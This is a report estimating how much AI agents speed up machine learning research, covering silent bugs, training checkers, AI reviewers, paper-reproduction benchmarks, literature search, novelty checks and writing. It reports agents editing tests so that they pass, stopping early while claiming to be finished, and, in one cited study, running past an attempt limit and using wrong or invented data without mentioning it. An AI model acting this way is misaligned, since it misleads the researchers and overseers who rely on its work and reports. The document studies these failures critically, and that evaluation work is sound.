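Alimena (2026), in *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era*, recommends that people design at least one check independently of the AI, such as comparing the code with a reference implementation or running a case in which the true effect is exactly zero, like the method-against-itself test. If an agent uses the wrong definition of a hard problem in its code, it may use the same definition in its tests, and the code will pass them. Bridgeford and colleagues add that agents sometimes change a test so that it passes, so researchers should at least read any edits to their tests.

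### Automatic checkers

Several tools check for errors inside the training process instead of relying on the loss. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) described an early one that tests a program before, during and after training. TrainCheck, which Jiang and colleagues built, learns invariants, or rules that should hold throughout training, from well-written example programs. For BLOOM, the rule would be that copies of the same layer on different GPUs must stay identical. The University of Michigan (2025) reported that TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced silent errors within one training step, while existing methods caught two. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries.

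It isn't meant to assess choices such as the learning rate, so it would not flag an undertuned baseline. It would probably also miss an unfair data split if the training steps themselves are correct.

Other tools compare a program with a reference. *TTrace* (2025) compares values from inside the model, because a buggy program's loss can stay close to the correct loss for many training steps. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) built TrainVerify, which proves that a plan for splitting a model across chips computes the same thing as the original model. The proof gives a stronger guarantee, but it covers only errors in the splitting.

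Amazon's checks cover more of the process, including data, saved checkpoints and optimizer steps. They were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems, while checks of whole training runs were the first to find only one. In one case, the program stored parameters in a 16-bit format with so few digits that small updates were lost to rounding. In a sample of weights that should have changed in a step, 92% stayed the same, yet the loss looked normal. The agent that operates the system can choose which checks to run but can't change the rules for passing them, which removes one obvious way to game the metrics.

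These checks need a trusted reference, and a new idea often has none. The researcher can compare her model's gradients with those of a standard implementation, but she has no reference for checking whether her rule for ranking problems by difficulty works as she intended.

### A second model as reviewer

A language model can review code that has no reference to check it against. Anthropic estimates that its Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, which is encouraging because expert engineers had missed them. But those bugs were in a live product and eventually caused visible problems, whereas an error in an experiment may never do so. The error may also lie in a decision about data or tuning that looks reasonable in the code.

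The earlier formula for expected time can be used to estimate how much such a reviewer could help. In that example, hidden errors add an average of 60 minutes per task and cut the speedup to 1.4. If a reviewer caught a third of them without taking any human time, the added time would fall to 40 minutes and the speedup would rise to about 1.7. In practice someone has to read the reviewer's reports, and Anthropic's estimate doesn't include how many false alarms they would contain.

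False alarms could be a serious problem for AI auditors. Luo and colleagues tested a language model as an auditor of AI-run research. Given only the finished paper, the model correctly judged whether the work had a flaw 51% of the time, close to chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. If it is equally accurate on sound and flawed experiments, and 10 out of 100 experiments are flawed, it would flag about 7 of the flawed ones and about 23 of the 90 sound ones. Only about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

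A reviewer that has to demonstrate each flaw it reports would waste less of the researcher's time. If it suspects leakage, for example, it can list the test problems that also appear in the training data, and she can check a few of them in a minute.

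## Can agents reproduce published results?

A researcher who reproduces a published result knows roughly what number her code should give, so she can notice some silent errors that she would miss in new work. She often has to reproduce a result before she can start her own experiment. For example, to show that easy-to-hard ordering helps, the researcher with the arithmetic project has to get the best earlier method working and compare the two. How hard it is to get that method working depends on what its authors released and what she wants from it.

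| Job | What she starts with | What she has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The paper, its code and its data | The same numbers from the same code |
| Rebuild | The paper alone | New code that gives the same results |
| Extend | The paper and usually its code | An answer to a question the paper didn't ask |

### Rerunning the authors' code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can rerun the code from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. Each paper has three difficulty levels. At the easy level, the agent receives the program's output and only has to find the right numbers in it. At the medium level, it gets instructions for building the software environment and has to run the code. At the hard level, it has little more than the README file and must set up the repository itself. At every level, the agent answers questions about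 the results, such as what accuracy a model reached after ten passes through the data. It succeeds on a paper only if all its answers are right.

In September 2024 the best agent scored 60% on the easy level of CORE-Bench and 21% on the hard level. Anthropic points out that the hard level was saturated fifteen months later. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's authors, announced this in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

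Better models were only part of the reason. Two pages of Princeton's leaderboard, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*, show the same model scoring 42% with the benchmark's own agent software and 78% with Claude Code. Correcting some grading errors by hand then raised the score to near the maximum.

Flaws in the test became visible once agents scored this well. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of the 45 hard tasks. They also found 20 tasks that an agent could solve without reproducing the result. In one of these, the agent could guess the name of a blue line in a plot because plotting software assigns colors in a standard order. The researchers removed or repaired the flawed tasks and added ten new ones. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the corrected version and the next four each solved 38, so the shortcuts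 don't explain the high scores.

An agent's stated confidence is little help in deciding which results to check. Across repeated runs of five agents, 93% of answers were right, but the agents' average confidence was 32%. Their confidence also predicted which answers were right no better than chance.

### A timed comparison

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized trial in which five of them tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Some attempts were manual, and others used Codex with GPT-5.4. Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as agent sessions. The true ratio is probably higher, because 5 of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the 25 agent sessions did.

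This ratio compares session lengths, not human time. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did everything once a person had started it. If a job takes two hours by hand and 57 minutes with an agent, but needs a person's attention for only 15 of those minutes, the speedup in human time is 8. Nadgir and colleagues don't report how much attention the sessions needed, so the actual speedup in human time could be quite different.

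The trial also favored easy cases. It included only results that needed less than 45 minutes of computing, and the machine learning papers had all won awards, so their code may be unusually well documented. Participants knew when they were using an agent and may have hoped for a particular outcome.

### How a model grades a rebuilt paper

Researchers don't always release their code. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) count reimplementing methods without released code among the tedious tasks that take up most of a researcher's working hours.

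*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 papers from the 2024 edition of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. An agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code itself without looking at the authors' code. The 10 runs out of 646 that used forbidden sources scored zero. A fresh machine then runs the agent's code from the beginning, which helps expose numbers that the agent typed in instead of computing.

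Each paper has a rubric, which Starace and colleagues wrote with one of the paper's authors. It divides the work into ever smaller requirements until each one is a single item that passes or fails. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 such items, or about 416 per paper. More important items have larger weights, and the score is a weighted average:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here *s* is 1 if an item passes and 0 if it fails, and *w* is its weight in the whole rubric.

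An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, as the grader. For each rubric item, the model is given the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files from the agent's work, and it marks the item as pass or fail. On attempts at five papers that people also graded by hand, the model's grades matched theirs on 83% of items, compared with 48% for random guessing. Grading with the model cost about $66 per paper.

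At that rate, the model would misjudge about 71 of a typical paper's 416 items. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total score is more reliable than any single decision. But if the model is consistently too lenient, every score will be too high.

### One paper, step by step

One of the 20 papers, *What Will My Model Forget?* by Jin and Ren, is about fine-tuning a language model to correct its mistakes, which can make it fail on examples it used to get right. The paper proposes ways to predict which ones. An agent that rebuilds it can lose points at every stage:

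1. It reads the paper and plans the experiments without seeing the rubric. **If a setting is missing from the paper, it has to guess.** PaperBench's clarifications fill some of these gaps, but a researcher working from an ordinary paper doesn't have them.
2. It writes the code. One rubric item requires code that collects a certain model's answers on a test set, grades them and builds two datasets from the grades. The judge can award this point from the code alone.
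3. It runs the experiments. Another item requires testing one version of the method, without a term called the frequency prior, on every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning setup in one of the paper's tables. **Agents often cut this stage short.** Their final scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the limit was 12 hours.
4. It compares its results with the paper's. A third item passes only if removing the frequency prior lowers the average score in every setup. An agent that ran one setup can't earn this point, even if its one number is right.
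5. It submits its work. **Most of the models tested often stopped early**, either saying that they had finished or blaming a problem they couldn't solve.

Suppose the three items had weights of 50, 20 and 30. An agent that wrote correct code but ran only one setup would score 50% without reproducing the finding. A score of 50% on PaperBench therefore doesn't mean half of a paper's results can be reproduced.

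Models newer than those of 2025 still stop early. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 using software that tells an agent to take the next step whenever it stops working and reminds it that it has plenty of time.

### Scores in 2025 and since

| Who | Papers | Time allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 12 hours | 21.0% |
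| o1 | 20 | 12 hours | 13.2% |
| o1, unable to stop early | 20 | 12 hours | 24.4% |
| o1, unable to stop early | 3 | 36 hours | 26.6% |
| People with machine learning PhDs or studying for one, best of three attempts | 3 | 48 hours of work | 41.4% |

o1 was ahead of the people at first but improved little after the first hour, and they overtook it after about a day. The people could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so their score doesn't show what someone achieves without AI. It also favors them that each chose papers they felt confident about, and that only the best of three attempts counted.

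Scores for the newest models on all 20 papers are hard to find, partly because a full test is expensive. In 2025, a 12-hour attempt by o1 at one paper cost about $400 before grading. Later tests often use fewer papers. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.2-Codex on ten, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* used three. Scores from these smaller tests aren't directly comparable with the 21% from 2025.

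The best current evidence comes from a harder test in other sciences, *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026). The company UniPat AI had experts turn 93 papers, mostly in physics, engineering, chemistry and biology, into tasks that required specialized software, such as antenna simulators. The ten systems tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The highest average score was 59%, but the most successful system fully reproduced (scored above 90% on) only 13 of the 93 results (14%), and 71 results were not fully reproduced by any system.

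Agents often built a reasonable model and ran it, but failed to show that the output supported the paper's claim. *PRBench* (March 2026) found a similar pattern on 30 physics papers. Agents understood the methods fairly well but consistently failed to reproduce the data. Current agents probably do better on machine learning papers, whose software they know well. A weakness of *PAPERBENCHX* is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, also graded the items that needed scientific judgement.

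### Going beyond the paper

Extending a paper is harder to test, because the answer isn't in the paper. For RExBench, experts wrote 12 extensions of published AI papers, according to a survey in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The same paper gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results.

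Agents have had more success when the goal is to beat a published result. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, April 2026), ChatGPT searched for recent journal papers that had public code and data and whose programs ran in under 30 seconds. Claude Code then read a paper, chose one measure and one dataset, reproduced the published result, and tried up to 20 times to beat it.

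It reported an improvement in all eleven fields tried, each within one working day. A program for combinatorial optimization became 193 times as fast, and one for bioinformatics typically became 10.5 times as fast. In machine learning on graphs, accuracy rose by 8%, but only after Claude Code replaced the paper's method with another and continued for 38 attempts, well past its limit.

Suwannik didn't audit the code or rerun it outside Claude Code, and says the gains should be carefully examined before anyone formally publishes them. Some comparisons were also loose. In network security, for example, the original simulator was not public, so Claude Code compared results from a simplified copy with those reported in the paper.

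Stopping at the first success can also make a lucky result look like an improvement, just as reporting the best of several tuning runs can. Luck could explain a small gain in accuracy, but not a program running 193 times as fast.

People still had a lot to do. Suwannik chose the fields, obtained access to online services and moved some experiments to larger datasets. In some cases Claude Code used the wrong data file or an invented dataset and produced plausible results without mentioning a problem. Someone would also have to check whether each improvement is new. The study didn't time anyone doing the same work by hand, so we can't calculate a speedup from "one working day".

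### Who is wrong when the numbers don't match?

Suppose the arithmetic researcher's agent rebuilds an earlier method and gets 66% accuracy where the paper reports 71%. The agent may have made a mistake, the paper may have left out a detail, or the published number may be wrong or come from a lucky run.

Published machine learning results often can't be fully reproduced. Siegel and colleagues looked at a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine learning papers. Only 18 of the 28 papers with code and data were completely reproducible. In six cases, the volunteers failed even after talking to the authors.

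These figures allow a rough estimate of whether the agent or the paper is at fault when results don't match. Suppose 643 of 1,000 papers are reproducible, the same rate as before, and an agent reruns their code with the 38-out-of-39 success rate from the corrected CORE-Bench. About 626 results will match and 374 won't. The agent will have made a mistake in about 26 of those 374 cases, or 7%, so a mismatch usually means there is a problem with the paper. If the agent instead has to rebuild each method and gets half of them wrong, 679 results won't match. The agent will have made a mistake in 500 of those cases, or 74%, so a mismatch is only weak evidence of a problem with the paper.

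The researcher could look for missing details by trying the plausible options. With five unspecified settings and two likely values for each, there are 32 combinations. At six hours per run, testing them all would take one GPU eight days, so emailing the authors may be faster. One combination might also give 71% by luck, so a match found by searching is weak evidence.

In the trial by Nadgir and colleagues, nobody matched the published score of 30.26 on one test of Latxa, a language model for Basque. The researchers had no verified answer other than the published one, so they couldn't tell whether that score or the attempts to reproduce it were wrong.

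Having to explain mismatched results limits how much time an agent saves. Suppose rebuilding a method takes 15 working days by hand, and an agent reduces this to three days of briefing and checking, a speedup of 5. If the numbers don't match the published ones, the researcher might need two more days to find out why in code she wrote herself, and four in code she has never read. The speedup then falls to 17/7, or about 2.4. Nobody has published measured times for this step, but an agent could plausibly cut the work on a baseline from weeks to days and still leave researchers disagreeing about one number.

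### Checking papers for conferences and journals

Siegel and colleagues suggested that conference organizers and journal editors could use agents to check submissions. CORE-Bench can't show how well this would work, because it includes only papers whose code is known to run correctly. An agent that treats every paper as reproducible could score well on the benchmark and still miss one that isn't.

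*PaperRepro* (2026) describes an agent for the harder task of rating the reproducibility of social science papers from 1 to 4. The agent gave the right score to 51% of 112 papers. Its accuracy was 75% on the easiest group and 33% on the hardest, where it often couldn't get the code to run.

An editor could still use such an agent as a first filter. In the example of 1,000 papers, rerunning the code would leave 374 mismatches for people to investigate. At two hours each, that would take 748 hours, compared with 2,000 for checking every paper by hand. The editor would also have to give authors a chance to respond, since about 26 of those mismatches would be the agent's mistakes.

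## Does AI make literature search faster?

Before the researcher spends two weeks on her arithmetic experiment, she has to find out what others have already done. That can mean four jobs, some with results that are easier for her to check than others.

| Job | Example | How she can tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Find a known paper | The one that introduced a dataset she remembers | She recognizes it |
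| Find all work on a question | Every study that ordered training examples by difficulty | She can't tell directly, because she doesn't see what the search missed |
| Summarize the work | What those studies found about arithmetic | She compares each claim with the paper it cites |
| Check whether an idea is new | Whether anyone has tried her rule for ranking problems | One match settles it, but finding no match does not |

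AI tools are good at finding a particular paper and drafting a summary. They still miss much of the relevant research on broad questions, and their advice about whether an idea is new can be wrong in either direction.

### How a deep research tool works

A deep research tool is an agent that searches for sources, reads them and writes a report with references. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe an early example in detail. If the researcher asks what is known about training on easy examples first, such a tool goes through roughly these steps:

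1. **Plan queries.** It turns her question into several short searches, ideally including terms she didn't use, such as "curriculum learning", the usual name for this method.
2. **Search.** OpenScholar compares her question with 234 million passages from 45 million open-access papers and keeps the 100 closest. It adds results from a web search and from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers.
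3. **Read.** A second model scores each passage for relevance. The best ten go to the model that writes the answer, with at most three from any one paper.
4. **Follow citations.** Some agents also look up later papers that cite a promising one. *AstaBench* gives its agents a tool for this.
5. **Write.** The model drafts an answer with references, lists up to three improvements, searches again if something is missing, and revises. It then checks that every claim that needs a reference has one.

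OpenScholar favors frequently cited papers both when it searches Semantic Scholar and when it ranks passages. This makes sense for a summary of established work, but it can leave out papers from the last month, which may matter most to a researcher checking whether her idea is new.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the returned papers that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search returns. Suppose 60 relevant papers exist, and a search returns 40 papers, 30 of them relevant:

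precision = 30 / 40 = 75%

recall = 30 / 60 = 50%

The researcher can measure precision by skimming the 40 papers, but not recall, because she doesn't know about the 30 relevant papers that the search missed.

A second search gives her a rough estimate of how many relevant papers exist. Suppose it returns 20 relevant papers, and 10 of them were among the 30 from the first search. The second search found a third of the papers she already knew about. If the two searches are independent, it also found about a third of all relevant papers, so the total is about 60. In practice, searches that use the same words tend to miss the same papers, so the estimate is usually too low.

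### How much do search agents find?

AstaBench, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, includes two literature search tests. In 2025, the best agent scored 90.7 out of 100 on the first, which has 75 biology questions that a single paper can answer. The same agent scored 39.7 on the second, which has 267 more demanding computer science queries. A general agent using GPT-5 scored 82.7 on the first test and 26.4 on the second. The tests cover different fields, so the type of search may not explain the whole gap in scores.

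*Inspire* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and even harder test. It used 476 recent computer science papers, each rewritten as an open problem with the solution removed. For each problem, an agent had to suggest up to ten earlier papers that would help solve it. Ding and colleagues compared these suggestions with the earlier work the original paper built on.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5, found 21.5% of those papers on average. It found at least one paper for 72% of the problems. Among problems with at least three papers to find, it found three or more for only 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash searched more, making 35 calls to the search tools per problem compared with 21 for Opus 5, but found 12% of the papers.

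Most of the loss happened during search, before the agents chose which papers to submit. Depending on the model, the search results for 17–56% of problems contained no papers from the answer list. One likely reason is that papers with a useful method may describe it in different words from those used in the problem.

The 21.5% probably understates how useful the suggestions were, because a paper that would help with another solution to the same problem counted as a miss. Ding and colleagues also didn't test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model. Still, a researcher who needs every relevant paper should not rely on a single AI search.

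### Are AI summaries as good as an expert's?

AI tools score much higher on writing reports with citations than on searching for papers. On 100 computer science questions in AstaBench, the best tool scored 88.7, OpenAI's Deep Research 79.4 and a simple GPT-5 agent 79.8. According to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge checks how many points from a program-generated list a report covers, how many of its paragraphs address the question, and whether its citations support its claims. A report can therefore score well even if it leaves out many relevant papers.

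Asai and colleagues compared AI summaries with human ones. PhD students and more senior scientists wrote 108 questions and answered them without language models. Each answer took 56 minutes on average. Sixteen scientists compared these answers with OpenScholar's. They preferred OpenScholar's answers to the human ones 51% of the time when it used a small model, and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without search in only about a third of cases.

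Length may explain some of this preference. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the two versions of OpenScholar wrote 706 and 1,447 words on average, while the experts wrote 424. The longer answers covered more but also gave readers more to check.

Whether such a tool saves time could depend on how long the researcher takes to check its references. She might spend 2 minutes asking a question and 10 reading the answer, which has 15 references. If she can check each reference in one minute, she spends 27 minutes instead of the 56 she would need without the tool, a speedup of about 2.1. If each takes three minutes, she spends 57 minutes and saves nothing. These checking times are invented, because none of these evaluations timed researchers working with and without a tool. They measured the quality of the answers, which can't be converted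 into a speedup.

Researchers care about references they can check. In Ai2's *SciArena* (2025), they compared pairs of AI answers without knowing which models wrote them. They had explained 985 of their choices by July 2026, when Ai2 closed the site. Citation quality came up in 23.4% of these explanations, more than any other reason. Only 5.0% mentioned factual accuracy, perhaps because a wrong claim is hard to spot without opening the paper.

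### Fabricated and misattributed references

A fabricated reference describes a paper that doesn't exist or combines a real title with invented details. A misattributed reference cites a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

AI models invent far fewer citations when they search for papers. When Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers from memory, 78–90% of the papers it cited did not exist. OpenScholar cites passages it has retrieved, so each reference is to a real paper.

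It does much less about the second problem. Asai and colleagues scored citations from 0 to 100, combining the share of claims with adequate support and the share of citations that support their claims. On computer science questions, GPT-4o scored 0.1 from memory and 39.5 as part of OpenScholar. The small model scored 47.9. Both models date from 2024, but the scores show that a system can cite real papers and still often fail to support its claims.

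Fabricated references have also reached published papers:

- **NeurIPS 2025.** *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes data from GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at this leading machine learning conference and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, or 1.1%. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.
- **ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025.** Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at these language-processing conferences. Half were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent one.
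- **SIGCSE TS.** *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports an increase from 3 fabricated references in 2025 to 17 in 2026 at this computing education conference.

These numbers are small compared with 78–90%. If a NeurIPS paper has 50 references, GPTZero's count is about one in 2,400 references. But authors presumably remove many fabricated references before they submit, and the investigators counted only those they could confirm. The counts also don't show which tools the authors used. Even if tools that search make each answer more reliable, the number of fabricated references in print can still rise, because more people write with AI and some use a model without search.

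Software can look for references that don't exist, but people still have to check what it flags. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. In one of these, the title and venue were real but every author was wrong. Claims misattributed to real papers take longer to detect because someone has to read the cited paper.

### Why is it harder to check whether an idea is new?

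One obstacle is that the researcher may not know which words to search for until she has found a relevant paper. Earlier work on her idea might use the term "curriculum learning", "self-paced learning" or "starting small", or describe the same rule for a task unrelated to arithmetic.

The other obstacle is that an empty search doesn't prove that nothing exists. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody has already answered her question, and her search would find that paper half the time. If she finds nothing, the chance that it exists is still

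(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%

If her search would find the paper 80% of the time, the chance that she repeats earlier work falls to 5%. On a two-week project of 80 hours, that reduces her expected loss from about 9 hours to 4, assuming repeated work is worth nothing to her. An extra hour or two of searching could therefore save her time overall.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on AI novelty checks. One experiment gave models questions that published papers had answered, but left those papers out of the reading list. When GPT-6 Astra remembered the missing paper from its training, it correctly identified the question as already studied in 92% of cases. When it didn't remember the paper, it was right in only 3 of 14 cases. A model can't remember papers that appeared after its training, so for recent work it depends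 on the search.

Models also make the opposite mistake of suggesting that an open question has largely been answered. Zyskind took 40 questions from papers newly accepted at COLM, a conference on language models, and let six AI systems search only the literature available before the submission deadline. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra said that 39 of the 40 questions had not been studied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 3. Most of the other answers acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having answered most of it. For all six systems, the gap between the yes-or-no answers and the ordinary answers was between 30 and 90 percentage points.

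Because all 40 questions were open, a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly. Zyskind so also tested the systems on a mix of studied and open questions, where their yes-or-no judgments were 89–99% accurate. Kong and colleagues concluded from research up to June 2026 that language models do not judge novelty reliably. Zyskind's results suggest that current models often judge correctly whether a question has been studied when they have the right papers, but explain their judgments badly.

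Part of the problem is that the systems misdescribe the papers they cite. On the COLM questions, they described a cited paper 43 times as answering the question or differing from it in only one main respect. A separate check by GPT-6 Astra found 34 of these claims wrong. When the systems checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34.

The researcher can get better advice by first asking for a yes-or-no judgment, then asking separately what the closest paper leaves unanswered. When Zyskind built answers from these two pieces, the share of open questions that Astra clearly described as open rose from 8% to 95%. Telling models to begin an ordinary answer with their judgment helped much less, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly studied. Of the five phrasings he tested on two models, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps.

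Answering an open question may add little to what is known, and models are worse at judging how much it would add. Zyskind compared models' novelty grades with human reviewers' grades for ideas submitted to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. Given one idea that reviewers had rated highly and one they had rated poorly, the models ranked the pair correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In their ordinary answers, the models said that 58% of the ideas with the top novelty grade had already been studied, compared with 28% of those with the lowest. This is probably because the models had been trained on the resulting papers, so they treated the ideas as existing work even when told to judge them as of the submission date.

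## How much time does AI save in writing papers?

Once her runs finish, the researcher with the arithmetic experiment has to write up the results. AI can produce a fluent draft in minutes, but it is less clear how much time this saves her. In the best-known timed experiment, AI cut writing time by 40%, but the participants wrote short business documents. Most of the evidence on research papers comes from surveys, counts of edits and counts of papers.

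### Six writing tasks

| Task | What AI can do | What she still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Propose an order for the sections | The main claim and the results behind it |
| First draft | Turn notes and results into paragraphs | What she did, why, and how sure she is |
| Language editing | Fix grammar and awkward sentences | A check that each sentence still means the same |
| LaTeX and figures | Write formatting code, tables and plots | The right numbers, and the point of each figure |
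| Shortening | Condense sentences and suggest cuts | A decision on what readers can do without |
| Replies to reviewers | Sort the comments and draft answers | New experiments, and a view on which criticisms are right |

Formatting in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most machine learning papers, is probably the safest writing task to delegate to AI. Faulty code often fails to compile, and a researcher can see layout problems on the page. Shortening text is riskier than it looks. If a model condenses "ordering helped on problems with up to four digits" to "ordering helped on arithmetic", the paper makes a claim that the researcher never tested.

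AI-written replies to reviewers can create work. If a reviewer asks about six-digit problems, a model can take a minute to draft a polite promise to test them, but the experiment may take a week. Kong and colleagues warn that these replies can promise revisions that researchers never make.

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) cites trials of a Google AI tool that gives feedback on drafts, held at ICML and at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Of the participants, 92.1% found the feedback helpful and 87.3% said it made their papers clearer, but both figures measure opinion rather than time saved. Of those who wrote theory papers, 35.4% found gaps that needed more than an hour to fix, so good feedback can improve a paper but make it take longer to finish.

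### A timed experiment from 2023

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang) reports an early 2023 experiment in which 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. They finished it in about 16 minutes, 1.7 times as fast as the others, who took 27. Graders who did not know who had used AI also rated their work 18% higher. The effect of using ChatGPT is probably larger than these differences, because a fifth of the people offered it did not use it and 10–20% of the comparison group did.

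A third of participants submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged, and those who edited it were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. Longer editing did not lead to better grades.

The tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails, did not require precise facts. In a research paper, every number and reference has to be right, and a model writing from memory may invent references. If checking facts had added 8 minutes to the 16, the speedup would have fallen to 27/24, or about 1.1. Noy and Zhang expected fact-checking to reduce the savings in real work. Current models make fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but an author still has to check for mistakes.

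### Editing abstracts by people and by AI

A later trial used scientific writing but mainly measured edits instead of time. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write new abstracts for 45 published computer science papers, then asked 297 people with a computer science background to edit three abstracts each. Some got the AI versions and others got the originals, and only half were told which they had. An edited abstract passed if at least two of three reviewers rated it better than the paper's original.

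| Abstract | Editor knew the source? | Characters changed, on average | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who did not know the source of each abstract changed about a fifth less in the AI abstracts than in the others. Reviewers passed both kinds about equally often, and the differences in pass rates are small enough to be chance.

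Fewer edits may not mean less time, since an author can spend ten minutes checking a sentence and then leave it unchanged. Editors with doctorates also changed the AI abstracts more than the human-written ones. About 80% of the editors were students, and all of them worked on other people's research, so we can't tell from the trial how long an experienced researcher needs for her own abstract.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analyzed 869 keystroke logs from this trial. Software scored the AI abstracts higher on sentence-level qualities, such as how clearly a sentence shows who is doing what, but lower on how well the sentences connect. People's edits did not remove these differences. When editors with at least a master's degree knew that AI had written an abstract, they swapped more words and phrases but restructured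 less, even though the AI abstracts most needed restructuring.

Language models' edits brought the weakest abstracts up to about average but made the best ones worse. Some of this is expected, because almost any change to a text with an extreme score tends to move it toward the average. Still, it is a reason for the researcher to ask for help with her weak paragraphs and leave the good ones alone.

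### More papers after authors adopt AI

In the largest study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They used software to look for signs of AI in the abstracts and counted authors as adopters from their first flagged paper. Compared with similar authors who had not adopted AI, the number of papers adopters posted rose by 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science).

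The gains were larger for people who probably write in a second language, judging by their names and institutions. For researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 43.0% on arXiv and by almost 90% on the other two servers. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN.

These figures don't measure time saved on writing. If an author works the same hours and produces 36.2% more papers, each paper takes 73% (1/1.362) of the time it used to. Faster writing could explain the whole gain only if writing used to take at least 27% of the time spent on each paper. For the largest increase, 89.3%, that share would have to be at least 47%. Some of these authors may also have used AI for other tasks or written smaller papers.

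Kusumegi and colleagues also say they can't show that AI caused the increase. Researchers may start using AI just when they have several papers to finish, and the software probably misses heavily edited AI text. The data end in June 2024, before much stronger models were released. The estimates leave out the core AI fields, so they don't directly describe machine learning researchers.

### What good prose used to tell a reviewer

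A reviewer with little time may take sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this by measuring the writing's complexity, based on sentence and word length. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of appearing in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference showed the same pattern.

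AI may let weak work sound as sophisticated as strong work without making the research itself worse. But reviewers lose writing quality as a quick way to sort papers, just as they receive more of them.

### Why don't more papers mean more research?

Suppose the researcher spends 100 hours on her experiment and 40 on writing it up, and AI then cuts the writing to 16 hours per paper. One paper would take her 116 hours instead of 140. She could also split the same results into two papers, which would double her publication count without any more experiments and take 132 hours, still less than one paper used to take.

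arXiv has seen more papers of this kind. On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with at most three active at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 to 40,363, and September's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In its announcement, quoted by Gault (2026), arXiv described an increase in "thin papers of narrow scope" and in salami papers, which spread one study over several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time.

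The limit doesn't affect most researchers, since few write 24 papers a year. Co-authors can also get around it easily by taking turns submitting, because it applies only to the person who submits, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen more without the limit.

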